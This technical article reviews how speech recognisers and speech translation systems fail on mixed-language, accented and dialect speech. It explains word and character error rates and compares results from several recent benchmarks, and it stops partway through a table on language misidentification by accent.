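# Testing Speech Recognition on Mixed-Language and Accented Speech: Failure Modes, Local Test Sets and Broad Benchmarks

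## Code-switching, accents, dialects and the word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into written text for dictation software, video captions and voice assistants. Speech translation turns speech in one language, or in a mixture, into text or speech in another. Both work best on speech that resembles their training data, which is mostly in one language at a time and in a standard variety. Many people change languages mid-sentence, or speak with an accent or in a dialect that the training data hardly contains, and the systems make many more errors on their speech.

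Even a strong recogniser can make many more errors on accented speech than on clean recordings. Tencent's Hy ASR 3.0, a recogniser that uses a language model, made about one error per hundred words on clean recordings of English audiobooks, about six on English speeches from the European Parliament, and about fifteen on the accented speeches in the same collection, according to its developers' *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026). Speech that mixes languages can be harder still. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five recognisers on YouTube and podcast recordings in which speakers of Amharic, Yoruba and ten other languages switch in and out of English. The best averaged 36 errors per hundred words.

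### Mixing languages

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation, often within one sentence. The switch can fall in three places.

Code-switching can occur between sentences. *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who says "I have an exam coming up" in Arabic and continues in English, "I need to prepare for it."

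Speakers can switch languages within a sentence. *Ceasing hate withMoH* (2021), a paper on detecting hate speech in mixed Hindi and English, gives the example of a Hindi speaker saying *bahar accha weather hai*, word for word "outside good weather is", to mean "the weather outside is nice".

The switch can also fall within a single word. The same paper gives the example *trophyian* ("trophies"), which adds the Hindi plural ending *-ian* to the English stem *trophy*. Arabic speakers similarly attach the Arabic for "the" to the front of English nouns such as *models*. Hamed and colleagues note that most researchers who label words by language give such words a separate "mixed" label because they belong to neither language.

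Speakers switch languages to signal who they are, to quote someone or to soften a request, among other reasons. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) reviews research that found Czech–English bilinguals, when speaking Czech, tend to switch to English for the words that carry the most information. This matters for testing because, if the pattern holds more widely, the switched words are few but often the ones a listener most needs.

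In most mixed sentences, one language supplies the grammar and usually most of the words. Linguists call this the matrix language. The embedded language supplies the words or phrases that speakers insert. *PIER* (Ugan, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence *das mit den bots glaub ich nicht* ("I don't believe that thing with the bots"), in which German is the matrix language and *bots* is the only embedded word.

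The distinction is useful but does not always work. Doğruöz and colleagues cite the sentence "I love Horlicks *maar hier's niks*", whose second half is Afrikaans for "but there's nothing there". Each clause has its own grammar, so neither language frames the other. They report that different methods of finding the matrix language agree reliably only when the sentence is a simple insertion, like the German one. Real collections contain many hard cases. In the English–Yoruba recordings that *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) uses to test recognisers, 3,336 of the 8,181 utterances with audio are classed as "balanced", more than are classed as either English-dominant or Yoruba-dominant. Test builders keep the term anyway, partly because many recognisers accept a language setting and the matrix language is the obvious value to give them.

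A switch point is a word whose language differs from that of the word before it. A single embedded word in mid-sentence creates two switch points. In *bahar accha weather hai*, *weather* switches into English and *hai* switches back. The English–Yoruba utterances average 2.6 switch points in 8.5 words, so nearly a third of the words are switch points. Ashungafac and colleagues counted 10.3 switch points per utterance in their Swahili recordings and 1.5 in their Nigerian Pidgin ones. Researchers use a separate measure, the Code-Mixing Index, for how evenly speakers divide an utterance between languages. It runs from 0 (one language only) to 100.

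Some foreign-looking words are loanwords, which have become an ordinary part of the borrowing language, so using one is not a code-switch. Korean, for example, has 버스 for "bus", which sounds almost the same as the English word. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiKE*, a Korean–English test set, that speakers mixing the two languages can use either form, so a transcript with either spelling is correct.

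Linguists disagree about where borrowing ends and code-switching begins. Shana Poplack (1980) kept the two apart, while Carol Myers-Scotton (1997) counted any embedded segment as a switch. Most of the work that Hamed and colleagues surveyed counts every foreign word as code-switching, because telling the two apart automatically is hard. The rule a test builder chooses changes how many switched words the test contains, so two tests of the same community can differ in apparent difficulty for this reason alone.

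### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that a group of speakers shares. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. When a Glaswegian and a Texan read the same sentence aloud, their accents differ. The Glaswegian's use of "outwith the city" where the Texan would say "outside the city" is a difference of dialect.

An accent changes how words sound but leaves the correct transcript unchanged, while a dialect changes the words themselves, which sometimes have no agreed spelling. With dialect, unlike accent alone, a recogniser can replace what the speaker said with its standard equivalent, and someone has to decide whether to count that as an error.

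Dialect and code-switching also overlap. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic on formal occasions and a national or local dialect in daily life, and they switch between the two much as others switch between languages. Hamed and colleagues treat this as one of the two main kinds of code-switching in the Arabic-speaking region, alongside switching into English or French. Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects share so much vocabulary that it is often unclear which one a word belongs to.

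### How a recogniser works

Most current recognisers have two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), describes the usual sequence. Software first cuts the audio into short overlapping slices, one every ten milliseconds, and measures the energy in each frequency band. The encoder, a neural network, turns these measurements into a shorter series of numerical summaries of the sounds. The decoder then produces the text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the encoder's output and the text so far. Its choices therefore depend both on the sound and on which words tended to follow one another in the training data, so it can tell "write" from "right" even though they sound the same.

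Recent systems go further by using a large language model as the decoder, one already trained on huge quantities of text before it processes any speech. Hy ASR 3.0 follows this design, with an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take. Its developers tested it on words that sound like other words and can be identified only from the rest of the utterance. It got 62% of them right, against 55% for the best competitor from outside the company, but still missed more than a third.

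Some recognisers do without a decoder of this kind. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes one that reads text directly off the encoder. It has only 470 million parameters and in early September 2026 was the fastest on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers. Faster models are usually less accurate. In the March 2026 update to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compared 86 systems on short English recordings, the best model of this type ranked 34th for accuracy. The top open models all paired an encoder with a decoder that takes account of earlier words.

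A decoder's reliance on earlier words can help or hurt its recognition of mixed speech. A decoder trained on few mixed sentences will treat a word from the other language as an unlikely continuation, no matter how clearly the speaker pronounced it.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, a scorer needs a reference transcript, meaning a careful human transcript of the same recording. The scorer first applies normalisation, a set of rules such as removing capitals and punctuation from both texts, so that differences of formatting do not count as errors. A program then lines up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest corrections and counts three kinds of mistake:

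- substitutions (S), where the output has a different word from the reference;
- deletions (D), where the output lacks a word that the reference has;
- insertions (I), where the output has a word that the reference lacks.

With N as the number of words in the reference, the formula is

**WER = (S + D + I) / N**

Here is an invented example with a ten-word reference. The dashes mark where one text has no matching word.

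| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | please | send | the | invoice | to | my | brother | before | – | friday | evening |
| Output | please | send | the | invite | to | – | brother | before | the | friday | evening |
| Error | | | | S | | D | | | I | | |

There is one substitution, one deletion and one insertion, so WER = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.3, or 30%. The formula's best-known shortcoming is that it gives all three errors the same weight, although the wrong noun would cause far more trouble than the stray "the".

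WER can exceed 100% because N, the number of words in the reference, is fixed while the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says "yes please" and the recogniser returns "thank you for watching this video", the best alignment has two substitutions and four insertions. Six errors over two reference words give a WER of 300%.

Okocha and Grant scored eleven systems on 2,000 English–Yoruba utterances in 2026. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general model that handles audio as well as text, had a WER of 202.9%. Insertions made up 65% of its errors, and some of its outputs repeated the same text in loops. A related model, Qwen2-Audio-7B, scored 137.1%, and in about a third of its outputs it copied part of its instructions into the transcript. A more direct instruction almost eliminated the copying and, on a set of 1,000 utterances, lowered its WER from 135.6% to 103.3%. A system that returned an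 empty transcript for every utterance would have scored exactly 100%, better than either model, because every reference word would count as a deletion. The best system in the test, Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, scored 66.1%.

### Character error rate

Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a scorer would have to decide where each word ends before counting words, and different decisions would give different scores. The usual solution is the character error rate (CER), which uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words. When an utterance mixes a language written without spaces and one written with them, many researchers count characters in the first and words in the second, then combine the two into a mixed error rate. Paik and colleagues do this for Korean and English, although Korean uses spaces.

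CER is also useful for languages with clear word boundaries, because it distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess. One wrong letter in a five-letter word counts as a full error in WER but as only a fifth of the word in CER, so the two figures can differ widely for the same output. On the African languages in *PazaBench* (2026), the recogniser omniASR-LLM-7B had a CER of 0.09 and a WER of 0.34. Comparing that CER with another system's WER would lead to the wrong conclusion.

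In the English–Yoruba test, one speaker said "mo love airports, but mo hate flying", where *mo* is Yoruba for "I". Parakeet returned "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". Only one of the seven reference words is correct, so the WER is 6/7, or 86%. The character error rate (CER) is only about 30%, because the output follows the sounds fairly closely. The transcript is still useless to anyone who wants to know what the speaker said, so a low CER alone is not evidence that a transcript is readable.

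### Test sets

A word error rate (WER) is hard to interpret without knowing what recordings it was measured on. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures for leading systems of 2023–24: 1.4% on clean English audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

A test set is a fixed collection of recordings with reference transcripts. Developers should keep it out of a system's training data so that the score reflects performance on new speech. A broad benchmark applies the same method to many languages so that researchers can compare them. FLEURS, for example, uses recordings of native speakers reading sentences aloud in 102 languages. A local test set contains speech from one community or user group and is used to measure how well systems work for those people.

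## Why recognisers fail when speakers mix languages

A recogniser that handles several languages needs a way to choose which one to write. Current systems use about four methods, and each fails differently on a mixed sentence. In *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) sent four commercial recognisers a recording of a sentence from an Egyptian speaker in May 2026. The sentence was *lazem neʿmel commit lil-code da ʿala el-main branch abl el-deadline bitaʿ bokra* ("we have to commit this code to the main branch before tomorrow's deadline").

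| System | What came back | WER |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | English words in Latin letters and Arabic words in Arabic letters, but "tomorrow's deadline" became "your deadline" | 42.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-transcribe | *commit* in Latin letters, *main branch* and *deadline* in Arabic letters | 50.0% |
| Google Chirp 3 | Everything in Arabic letters, with the meaning intact | 57.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Speech | English only, including "Comet", "Liquid" and "Dallas" | 78.6% |

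Abdoli and colleagues included this extreme example because WER and a second, meaning-based score differed unusually widely on it. Still, the four systems rank in the same order across all 1,200 test utterances, which mix English into Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian or German. Scribe v2 averaged a WER of 13.2%, gpt-4o-transcribe 38.6%, Chirp 3 39.4% and Azure 43.6%. The researchers picked difficult utterances and had native speakers perform them from a script, so ordinary bilingual conversation could give quite different rates.

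### One language per segment

Azure Speech identifies the language before it transcribes. It divides the audio into segments, a classifier assigns each segment one language from a list the customer supplies, and the recogniser decodes the whole segment in that language.

Microsoft's developer guide *Implement language identification* describes two modes. One identifies the language once, within the first few seconds. The other, called continuous, repeats the check as the audio goes on but cannot detect a change inside a sentence. Microsoft gives the example of a person who speaks mainly Spanish and inserts some English words. The classifier must return a language from its list, so if the list contains French and English and the audio is in German, it returns French or English.

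Azure apparently treated the Egyptian sentence as English, so it transcribed the Arabic as similar-sounding English words. *Lazem neʿmel* ("we have to") became "Azam Neville" and *lil-code* became "Liquid". Azure got *main*, *branch* and *deadline* right and the other eleven words wrong.

When a recogniser chooses the matrix language, it can garble the embedded words instead. In the same test, a Persian speaker said they were too stressed about a *final exam* to *focus*, with the italicised words in English. Azure wrote that the speaker was stressed about *fāyl azizam*, Persian for "my dear file", and turned *focus* into the Persian word for "fax". This transcript lost the meaning but had only three errors in thirteen words, a WER of 23.1%. Scribe v2 wrote "final exam" correctly in Persian letters but had a higher WER, 53.8%, because the reference had the English in Latin letters and split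 some Persian words differently.

When Abdoli and colleagues switched on continuous mode, Azure's average WER fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Checking the language again helps when it changes between segments, but most switches in this test occur within segments.

In April 2026, shortly before the test, Microsoft announced a second recognition pass for the service, which runs over each complete utterance and replaces the quick first transcript. SolarRezaei (2026), in *Introducing Post-Stream Refinement*, explains that live recognisers have to commit to words before the sentence is over, which makes mid-sentence switching especially hard for them. Microsoft reports that the second pass cut errors by a double-digit percentage in internal and partner tests, with the largest gains on long utterances and multilingual speech, but it gives no figure for mixed sentences. Abdoli and colleagues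 do not list the second pass among their settings.

A newer Microsoft model covers 60 languages and detects the language automatically. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (September 2026) makes no claim about switching within a sentence, and its sample output attaches one language code to each phrase. Even if the text is right, a developer cannot tell from these codes where a speaker switched within a phrase.

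### One language label for the decoder

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, and researchers still use it as a standard point of comparison. Its decoder begins each output with one marker for the language and another for the task, either transcription or translation into English. The user can set the language, or the model predicts it from the audio. The decoder then uses that single language marker when predicting every word that follows.

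Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, a review of 127 papers, note that OpenAI trained Whisper only on single-language recordings. The marker for German therefore came before German speech and never before a German sentence full of English. The review covers two attempts to get around the single label:

- Shan and colleagues (2019) had a recogniser predict the language at every time step instead of once at the start, and this worked better. They argued that a single opening label suits people who change language between sentences.
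- Peng and colleagues (2023) gave Whisper two language markers side by side. Its accuracy on mixed speech improved, although it had never received such a pair in training.

Changing the language label mostly moves errors from one language to the other. Okocha and Grant ran Whisper large-v3 twice on their 2,000 English–Yoruba utterances. With the label set to English, it got 36.8% of the English words and 98.9% of the Yoruba words wrong. When it detected the language automatically, the Yoruba errors fell slightly, to 96.6%, and the English errors rose to 46.0%.

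### One decoder for many languages

Some newer systems do not need the language specified in advance. In principle, a single decoder can transcribe any language it was trained on at any point in a sentence. According to Deepgram, as Abdoli and colleagues report, its Nova-3 recogniser follows the speaker's switches without routing between languages, after training on synthetic mixed speech "at massive scale" and on curated real recordings.

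Nova-3 had a WER of 5.0% on the German–English utterances. A decoder of this kind can handle only the languages covered by its training. Nova-3 supports mixing among ten languages, but not Arabic or Persian, so Abdoli and colleagues left it out of the other three pairs.

A system can also accept any language and still favour one at a time. Abdoli and colleagues put Scribe v2 and Chirp 3 in the same class because neither needs a language setting, yet their WERs on Egyptian Arabic were 13.1% and 59.7%. Part of that gap comes from Chirp 3 writing English words in Arabic letters, which the scoring counts as errors. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* says the automatic mode infers and transcribes "in the most prevalent language". This reads like a choice of one language for the recording, which may explain the Arabic spellings.

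Chirp 3 can also drop the matrix language. When one Egyptian speaker said "the new feature we're making will need integration with an external API", with the technical terms in English and the rest in Arabic, Chirp 3 returned only "new feature".

### A language model as the decoder

OpenAI built gpt-4o-transcribe on GPT-4o, a large language model. Abdoli and colleagues expected what the model had learned from text to help when sound alone doesn't show which language a word belongs to. But its average of 38.6% was hardly better than Chirp 3's. In the Egyptian sentence, it wrote one English term in Latin letters and the next two in Arabic letters.

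Okocha and Grant's test produced better results for this design, but also its worst failures. Kimi-Audio, an open model that pairs an audio encoder with a language model, perfectly transcribed the Yoruba–English sentence about airports that Parakeet, a dedicated recogniser, had garbled. Kimi-Audio's overall WER of 66.2% was almost the same as Parakeet's, but it made fewer errors around the language switches.

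On another utterance, mostly in Yoruba, Kimi-Audio repeated a short phrase over and over and reached a WER of 439%. Other models of this type turned Yoruba clauses into English paraphrases or wrote text in unrelated scripts. These models can do many things with a recording besides transcribe it, and instructions are a weak way to restrict them to transcription. Telling Qwen2.5-Omni not to translate raised its WER on 1,000 utterances from 183.0% to 194.1%.

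### Too little mixed speech in training

Transcribed recordings of mixed speech are scarce, which limits all four designs. Agro and colleagues found more than 38 datasets covering over 35 language pairs, but about 55% of the papers they reviewed deal with Mandarin and English, and most pairs have only one dataset. The main African collection in their review, taken from South African soap operas, has about 3.6 hours of mixed speech across four languages.

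Developers can synthesise the missing mixed-language speech, but training on it can make a good recogniser worse. In *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR*, Ugan and Waibel (2026) used GPT-4o to put English words into German sentences, voiced the sentences with a speech synthesiser, and trained Whisper further on the result. They tested it on German–English sentences from CS-FLEURS, a mixed-language dataset based on FLEURS. They measured both WER and the point-of-interest error rate (PIER), which counts errors only on chosen words, in this case the English ones.

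| Version of Whisper v3 turbo | WER, German only | WER, mixed | PIER, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5% | 11.5% | 26.6% |
| Standard further training, 10,000 utterances | 20.8% | 33.6% | 62.1% |
| Standard further training, 246,000 utterances | 13.0% | 20.0% | 43.5% |
| Method that limits changes to the model, 246,000 utterances | 9.3% | 10.9% | 20.8% |

Standard further training made the model lose much of its existing ability and recognise even the English words less accurately. The gentler method, which changes few of the model's weights, improved recognition of the English words but made German recognition slightly worse. It reached its best PIER, 17.9%, with just 1,000 utterances, after the researchers discarded all but the cleanest synthetic speech, so more mixed-language data is only part of the solution.

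Results from Ashungafac and colleagues suggest that targeted training on a larger scale helps. On their mixed-language recordings, version 2 of Sahara, a recogniser for African languages, had an average WER of 59.9%, and version 2.5 had 35.9%. The researchers, who work for Sahara's maker, Intron, credit data and training decisions but do not say which.

### The pull of the matrix language

The sound and the earlier words, the two influences on a decoder's choice, combine roughly like this:

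**P(word | sound, earlier words) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | earlier words)**

The formula shows how a recogniser can get a clearly pronounced word wrong, although modern decoders do not calculate the two factors separately. In an invented example, the sound fits the English *matter* three times as well as the German *meta*, but after a run of German words *meta* is twelve times as likely. Multiplying the two factors favours *meta* by four to one.

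Whisper made this substitution in an example from Ugan and Waibel. The speaker says *alles im universum besteht aus matter*, "everything in the universe consists of matter", and uses *matter* again a few words later. Whisper wrote *meta* both times, but correctly transcribed the English phrase *tiny particles* in the same sentence. Presumably no common German phrase sounds like *tiny particles*, so Whisper had no German phrase to replace it with. If that is right, the words most at risk are those that sound like a word in the matrix language, and a test builder can look for these in advance.

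Recognisers make similar errors on Nigerian Pidgin. Most of its vocabulary comes from English, so it is often unclear whether a word is Pidgin or a switch into English. One speaker in Ashungafac and colleagues' recordings begins an utterance with *gats continue with the person*, where *gats* means "have to". Sahara 2.5 transcribed *gats* as "gatz", Google's Gemini 3.6 as "Gas", and both ElevenLabs and Omnilingual ASR, Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, as "guys".

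Ashungafac and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this ambiguous word, arguing that every system handled the plainly Pidgin phrase *I dey do am professionally* a few words later. But in their own transcripts, Omnilingual turned that phrase into "are you doing professionally" and Sahara left out *dey*. A simpler explanation for the errors in both places is that the systems were trained on far more standard English than Pidgin and drift towards it wherever the sound allows.

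### English words with Swahili sounds

Speakers often pronounce an English word with the sounds of the main language they are speaking, and a recogniser that learned the word from native English speech may miss it. In one Swahili recording, a builder describes his *plaster work*. The human transcriber wrote *plasta work* and, at one point, *plaster weki*, spellings that suggest Swahili vowels. Grammar can also change a word. German speakers say *downgeloadet* for "downloaded", which adds German inflection to an English verb and will be rare in the training text of either language.

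Giving the languages a common set of symbols does not remove the problem. In experiments that Agro and colleagues review, a shared character set made systems more likely to confuse similar-sounding symbols from different languages. Using a reduced set of shared sounds for Hindi and English raised the word error rate, and the researchers attributed the increase to words that had become indistinguishable.

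The evidence that pronunciation causes these errors is weaker than the evidence that recognisers are biased towards the matrix language. None of these tests kept the sentence the same and varied only the accent of the embedded words. In the Swahili recording, three of the four systems recognised *plaster work* from the same audio.

### Deleted phrases

The fourth recogniser, Omnilingual, leaves out all the English in the builder's two sentences, including four mentions of plaster. The remaining Swahili is about doing work, finishing 90% of it and starting on the inside walls. Ashungafac and colleagues call the result fluent and grammatical. The phrase *kazi ya ambayo* ("work of which") is missing the noun after "of", but someone skimming the transcript could easily miss the error.

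The likely cause is the language label combined with the influence of the matrix language. Omnilingual's guidelines call for one label per utterance, which here was Swahili. The label alone cannot explain the failure, because Ashungafac and colleagues gave every system the same information and the other systems kept the English.

The reference has 29 words, and Omnilingual dropped the 8 in the English phrases. With three other errors, its WER for the utterance is 11/29, or 38%, close to its average across all the Swahili recordings (39.2%). A tester looking only at WER would therefore have no reason to open this transcript and find that the subject of the conversation is missing.

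### Translation instead of transcription

*Can Voice Agents Handle Bilingual Customers?* (2026), a ServiceNow study published by Hugging Face, tested seven systems on synthetic calls to IT and personnel departments. The calls mix English into Spanish, French, Canadian French or German. Whisper large-v3 turbo came last, with word error rates between 16% and 61% depending on the language pair. When the researchers set no language, Whisper tended to translate the mixed speech into English.

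The single language label probably explains this too. If the model labels a mostly German recording as English, an English translation best fits both the label and the content, and OpenAI trained the original Whisper to translate as well as transcribe. The researchers found that Whisper trailed the others by much less on scores that measure meaning. A helpdesk that only needs the gist might accept this output, but a court or clinic that needs the speaker's own words could not use it.

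### Words in the other script

Amharic uses the Ethiopic script, so a transcriber who hears an English word has to choose an alphabet for it. One recording describes a professor who left Addis Ababa for America and studied at two universities there. The transcriber wrote four items in Latin letters. The systems disagreed with the transcriber and with each other:

| | professor | America | Williams College | Yale University |
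|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | Latin | Latin | Latin | Latin |
| Sahara 2.5 | Latin | Latin | Latin | Ethiopic |
| ElevenLabs | Ethiopic | Ethiopic | Latin, as "William College" | Latin |
| Gemini 3.6 | Ethiopic | Ethiopic | Ethiopic | Ethiopic |
| Omnilingual | Ethiopic | Ethiopic | Ethiopic | Ethiopic |

Part of the problem is that the right script can be ambiguous. Amharic has an established spelling of *professor*, so Ethiopic letters are a reasonable choice for that word. They are harder to defend for *Williams College*, which is not a loanword. Gemini and Omnilingual seem to have written everything in the script of the matrix language. ElevenLabs and Sahara varied the script from word to word, and neither matched the transcriber throughout.

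Unlike a deletion, this symptom can be harmless, because anyone who reads Amharic can still identify the college. But software that searches for the name in Latin letters will miss it, and a respelled name raises the error rate as much as a wrong one.

### Switching itself or a weak second language?

A recogniser that gets the Yoruba words wrong in a mixed sentence may get Yoruba wrong in any sentence. If so, the errors come from poor recognition of Yoruba rather than from the switching, and training on more Yoruba would help more than training on more mixed recordings.

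For several African languages, the evidence suggests that recognisers fail on mixed speech because they are weak in one of the two languages. In Okocha and Grant's test, the eight systems that only transcribed got between 33% and 46% of the English words wrong and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words. Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, which had the lowest WER of the eight, is an English-only model, so its failure on Yoruba is expected. Whisper lists Yoruba as a supported language but did little better on it.

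In Ashungafac and colleagues' recordings, the amount of switching does not explain why recognisers did much worse on Luganda than on Swahili. Speakers mix English into both languages about equally, with a Code-Mixing Index of 25.7 for Swahili and 25.6 for Luganda, and the Swahili speakers switch more often, about 29 times a minute against 20. Yet the word error rate, averaged over five systems, was 38.4% for Swahili and 81.2% for Luganda.

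Training seems to account for much of the difference in error rates between languages. Gemini 3.6 had a word error rate of 36.4% on Swahili and 96.0% on Luganda. Sahara 2.5, which Intron built for African languages, had rates of 34.1% and 43.9% respectively. The Luganda sample has only 362 utterances, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Switching languages can itself cause errors, even when a system recognises both languages well. In Ugan and Waibel's tests, Whisper's WER was 8.5% on German sentences and 13.6% on English ones, but it got 26.6% of English words wrong when they appeared in German sentences. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ.

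The ServiceNow study used a better design, with each utterance produced in three versions that had the same content: mixed, entirely in English and entirely in the other language. The differences between their error rates show how much error the mixing adds, which was little for the best systems. The comparison can mislead when a system translates. Whisper did better on mixed speech than on speech entirely in the other language because it was translating into English, and a mixed sentence already contains some of the English words it writes. Its better score on mixed speech is therefore not evidence that it handles code-switching well.

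In all seven systems and all four pairs, errors gathered on the English words, although English is usually the strongest language of such systems. A weak second language cannot explain that. The study found two further signs that mixing matters:

- Utterances with more switches were more likely to contain an error. This was clearest in French–English, where it held for six of the seven systems.
- Among utterances with errors, those that mixed the languages more evenly tended to have more of them. This held for four of the seven systems in German–English.

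The researchers point out that the English parts may simply contain more technical terms and names, which are hard to recognise in any sentence. The voices were also synthetic, generated by ElevenLabs, whose own recogniser came first, so its lead may be smaller on human callers.

Okocha and Grant did not record the same sentences in English alone or Yoruba alone, so it is unclear why the systems got a third or more of the English words wrong. Nigerian accents, the recording conditions and the switching itself could each have contributed, although the errors peak at switches into Yoruba.

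## Why recognisers fail on accents and dialects

Recognisers can also produce poor transcripts for people who never switch languages but have an accent or speak a dialect. The training data may have included too little of their pronunciation, vocabulary or grammar. If the dialect has no settled spelling, the system tends to write the standard language instead. Sometimes it misidentifies the speech as another language.

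### Unfamiliar pronunciation

When pronunciation causes an error, the wrong word usually sounds like the right one. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) classified by hand the errors in transcripts of speech by thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man talked for about five minutes into a good microphone in a quiet room. The recogniser was CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper built to write down exactly what people say.

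The recogniser made 1,341 errors, affecting about a tenth of the text. Of these, 59% were substitutions, and two-thirds of the substitutions shared at least some sounds with the original. "You support Leicester" came out as "You sport less time", and *Gurmukhi*, the script in which Sikhs write Punjabi, came out as "good monkey".

Nonsense like that is easy to spot, but about a quarter of the substitutions sounded like the original and fitted the sentence while changing its meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

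The study has no speakers with a standard accent, so it is unclear how many of these errors the accent caused. Place names and religious terms are difficult in any accent. In 2023, Harrington compared accents in a smaller set of speakers and found that most errors were substitutions for West Yorkshire speakers and deletions for speakers of standard southern English. This suggests that an unfamiliar accent mainly leads recognisers to output similar-sounding words.

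Some researchers have traced errors to particular sounds. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), an analysis of Appalachian English, attributes 50.2% of the errors in its Southern recordings to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of vowel changes in the American South.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of pronunciation is to have speakers with different accents read the same text under the same conditions. *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025) includes such a comparison, in which the word error rate was nearly twice as high for Singaporean English as for American English.

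### Unfamiliar words and grammar

Because the decoder relies on earlier words, it also tends to replace non-standard grammar with standard forms. One of the men in the British study said "I were like, just messing about", and CrisperWhisper wrote "I don't like just messing about". A milder error is changing "they was" to "they were", which keeps the meaning but no longer matches the speaker's words.

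Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared the effects of pronunciation and grammar on five open recognisers, all of them small or several years old. They used 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers and looked at two features:

- **Dropped consonants.** Speakers may leave off the last consonant of a cluster, so that *test* sounds like *tes*.
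- **Missing *is* or *are*.** Speakers may leave out the verb where standard English requires it, as in "They almost alike".

A missing verb raised the WER of the whole utterance more than a dropped consonant did. The dropped consonant mainly caused an error in that one word, and it raised the WER significantly in only one of the five systems. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up and neither made the other worse, although Mojarad and Tang cannot rule out a moderate interaction.

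The missing verb probably does more damage because it leaves the decoder with a sequence of words that was rare in its training data. A system can also raise its error rate by adding the verb. If the reference is "they almost alike" and the system writes "they are almost alike", the extra word counts as an insertion, and the WER is 33%.

The result for dropped consonants is less certain. Mojarad and Tang used software to label whether each speaker had dropped the consonant, and its labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of the words and another's on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Mislabelled words can make the measured difference smaller, so the true effect may be larger than measured.

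Unfamiliar vocabulary is even harder for a recogniser, but it is also rarer. For *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues collected four hours of radio recordings in which professional speakers read children's stories in Franconian, Bavarian and Swabian dialects. They compared the dialect version of each sentence with a Standard German version, then checked Whisper large-v3's output on a sample of 4,200 words.

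| How the dialect word relates to the Standard German one | Share of words | Whisper's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 45% | 10% |
| Different pronunciation or ending | 47% | 20% |
| Different word | 2% | 63% |

Whisper was three times as likely to fail when speakers used a different word as when they pronounced a word differently. But in a hundred words of this speech, differences in pronunciation or word endings would lead to about nine errors, and differences in vocabulary to about one.

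Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, also found that pronunciation accounted for most of the errors, although Newcastle English has its own pronouns, such as *yous* for plural "you" and *wor* for "our". Work to lower the average WER should therefore start with pronunciation. Any local words the system must recognise need a separate test, because they hardly affect the average.

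### Dialects without a settled spelling

None of the dialects in the German radio stories has a widely used spelling. Blaschke and colleagues had a transcriber write each sentence twice, once in an improvised spelling that follows the sound and once in Standard German. The two versions differ in 57% of their words on average, so a perfect Standard German transcript would have a very high word error rate if scored against the dialect version.

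Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German version. In one sentence the speaker says *zach ich eich* ("I'll show you"), and Whisper wrote the standard *zeig ich euch*. It got other parts of the sentence wrong. For example, it transcribed the verb for "search" as *Lesung* ("a reading"), apparently because the end of the previous word ran into the verb.

The decoder seems to push transcripts towards Standard German. XLS-R produces text directly from its encoder, and its transcripts stayed closer to the sound of the dialect. The larger version of the model had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect spelling and 33% against Standard German.

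When its output was scored against Standard German references, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 31% on the dialect recordings and 9% on Standard German recordings from the same series. Part of that gap comes from output that is acceptable German but differs from the reference. For example, where the reference has *Mathildas Geldstück* ("Mathilda's coin"), Whisper kept the speaker's *der Mathilda ihr Geldstück*, roughly "Mathilda her coin", which Germans also say informally. Native speakers rated a sample of the transcripts 3.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, which is better than a WER of 31% might suggest.

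Either version can be right, depending on the use, so a test builder has to choose a spelling rule before anyone can score the output.

### The wrong language

An accent can cause Whisper to misidentify the language being spoken. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) tested Whisper-small on 1,000 English clips per accent.

| Accent | Clips identified as English |
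|---|---|
| Midwestern US | 100% |
| Scottish | 96.8% |
| Welsh | 91.8% |
| Singaporean | 75.2% |
| Filipino | 74.5% |
| Malaysian | 61.4% |

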